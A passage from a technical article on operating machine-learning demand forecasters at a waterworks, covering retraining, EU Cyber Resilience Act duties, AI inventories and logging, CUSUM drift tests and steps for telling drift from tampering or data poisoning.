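If a forecasting model does badly on holiday mornings, no single weight is responsible, so the supplier has to retrain it with more holidays in the data. Retraining can change the model's answer to every input, including the ones it used to get right. Engineers therefore have to repeat the complete acceptance test, whereas after a conventional patch they can use the list of changes to decide what to retest.

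Retraining can also affect the safety case, because a model that keeps the tank fuller makes the high-level switch operate more often. The owner should review the switch's safety assessment after each retraining, which takes little time if the simulated year shows the same range of levels as before. A model inside a safety function would need formal validation after each retraining, which is another reason to keep models out of safety functions.

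Until a corrected model is ready, the plant can add a rule to the output check. For the holiday problem, the PLC could use fallback control on those ten days. Plants already use similar compensating countermeasures for controllers they can't patch.

### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, including software sold separately. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, which here means the model's supplier. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the others apply from 11 December 2027.

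A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on the market. A break-in that let someone alter the weights before delivery would probably count as a severe incident, so European plants now have some legal backing for the breach clause in their contracts.

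From December 2027, manufacturers must also:

- draw up an SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level components
- correct vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates securely
- provide security updates free of charge, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product
- separate security updates from new functions where this is technically feasible
- support the product for at least five years, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter

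The Act generally calls for automatic security updates, which would be unsuitable for a pump. Its recitals exempt products for industrial environments where an automatic update could disrupt operations. The waterworks can therefore insist on installing every package itself.

Suppliers can easily separate security fixes from functional changes in a library, but often can't do so in model weights. If a supplier retrains a model because someone poisoned the training data, the security update also changes the model's forecasts. A requirement to separate the two where "technically feasible" allows for this, but the plant should still ask for library fixes without new weights.

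A five-year support period is short for equipment that stays in service for 15 to 25 years. The Act ties the support period to how long users can expect to use the product, so an owner can argue for a longer one, preferably before signing the contract. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Routine retraining for the same purpose probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, but changing an advisory model into one that writes setpoints may well count.

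### An inventory and a separate identity

CISA asks owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them. For each model, the waterworks could record the version, package hash, datasets, host, write permissions, release date and responsible engineer. Maruseac hopes that a search tool called GUAC will eventually connect such records automatically. An owner could then mark a dataset as faulty and see every model in use that depends on it, though a spreadsheet is enough to do this for three models.

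CISA also wants logs to identify the AI system separately from users and ordinary machines. If the model wrote setpoints under an operator's account, investigators could not tell whether the model or the operator chose the setpoint that emptied the tank. At the waterworks, each entry should contain the inputs, the proposal, the release number, the result of the output check and the value read back from the PLC. At 2 kilobytes per entry, 96 entries a day take up about 70 megabytes a year, so there is no reason to delete any. The log should be kept on a separate machine, where the model server can add entries but cannot edit them.

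### Drift tests and their false alarms

The simplest sign of drift is a growing difference between forecast and actual demand. One monitoring method CISA gives as an example is statistical process control, which compares each new error with the normal spread of past errors. CISA's example of a maintenance model requires false alarms to be rare but includes no specific rate, so the owner has to choose one.

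Suppose the forecaster's daily error averages zero with a standard deviation of 4%, and demand then rises permanently by 4%. The table compares three tests, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from day to day.

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| One day's error exceeds 12% | 370 days | 44 days |
| A week's average error exceeds 4.5% | 7 years | 19 days |
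| A running sum exceeds 20 points | 465 days | 10 days |

The running sum, which statisticians call CUSUM, accumulates small errors that a daily limit ignores:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + error − 2)

Errors are in percentage points. A second sum tracks errors in the other direction. On ordinary days the subtraction keeps both sums near zero, but a lasting error of 4 points makes one of them grow by about 2 points a day.

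Running more tests produces more false alarms. A company that runs the CUSUM test on twenty tanks would get a false alarm about every 23 days. Checking a single tank every quarter-hour against a limit of three standard deviations would produce one every four days. The true rates will be higher than in the table because real errors come in runs, as when a heatwave lasts longer than a day. Before switching a test on, engineers should run it on last year's records and count the alarms.

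### Telling drift from an attack

An alarm shows that forecasts and measurements disagree, which could have several causes. The waterworks can narrow them down in this order:

1. Compare the hashes of the files on the model server with the signed manifest. If they differ, someone has altered the model or installed it wrongly.
2. Run the logged inputs through a clean copy of the package on a separate machine. If its outputs differ from the logged ones, suspect the server or the log.
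3. Compare the inputs with evidence from outside the network, such as a tape measurement of the tank level or customers' water bills. If they disagree, an instrument has failed or someone is falsifying its readings.
4. Run the previous version on the same inputs. If it forecasts clearly better, the newer training data are suspect, perhaps because someone poisoned them.
5. If none of these finds a fault, look for a physical cause, such as new houses or a leaking main.

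The first two checks take minutes, so an operator can run them before calling anyone. The third may take days, since only the tape measurement is quick. Meanwhile, the pump can run on fallback control, which uses a little more electricity. At a plant that loses more without its model, operators will be tempted to assume drift and keep using the model. The owner should decide before the first alarm how long they may do so.

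Timing can also help distinguish drift from an attack. Drift usually builds up over weeks and has a cause that someone in the town can identify. A change that starts within an hour of a remote session or a new release is suspicious. But an attacker can imitate drift by falsifying a reading a little more each week, so a slow change doesn't rule out an attack.
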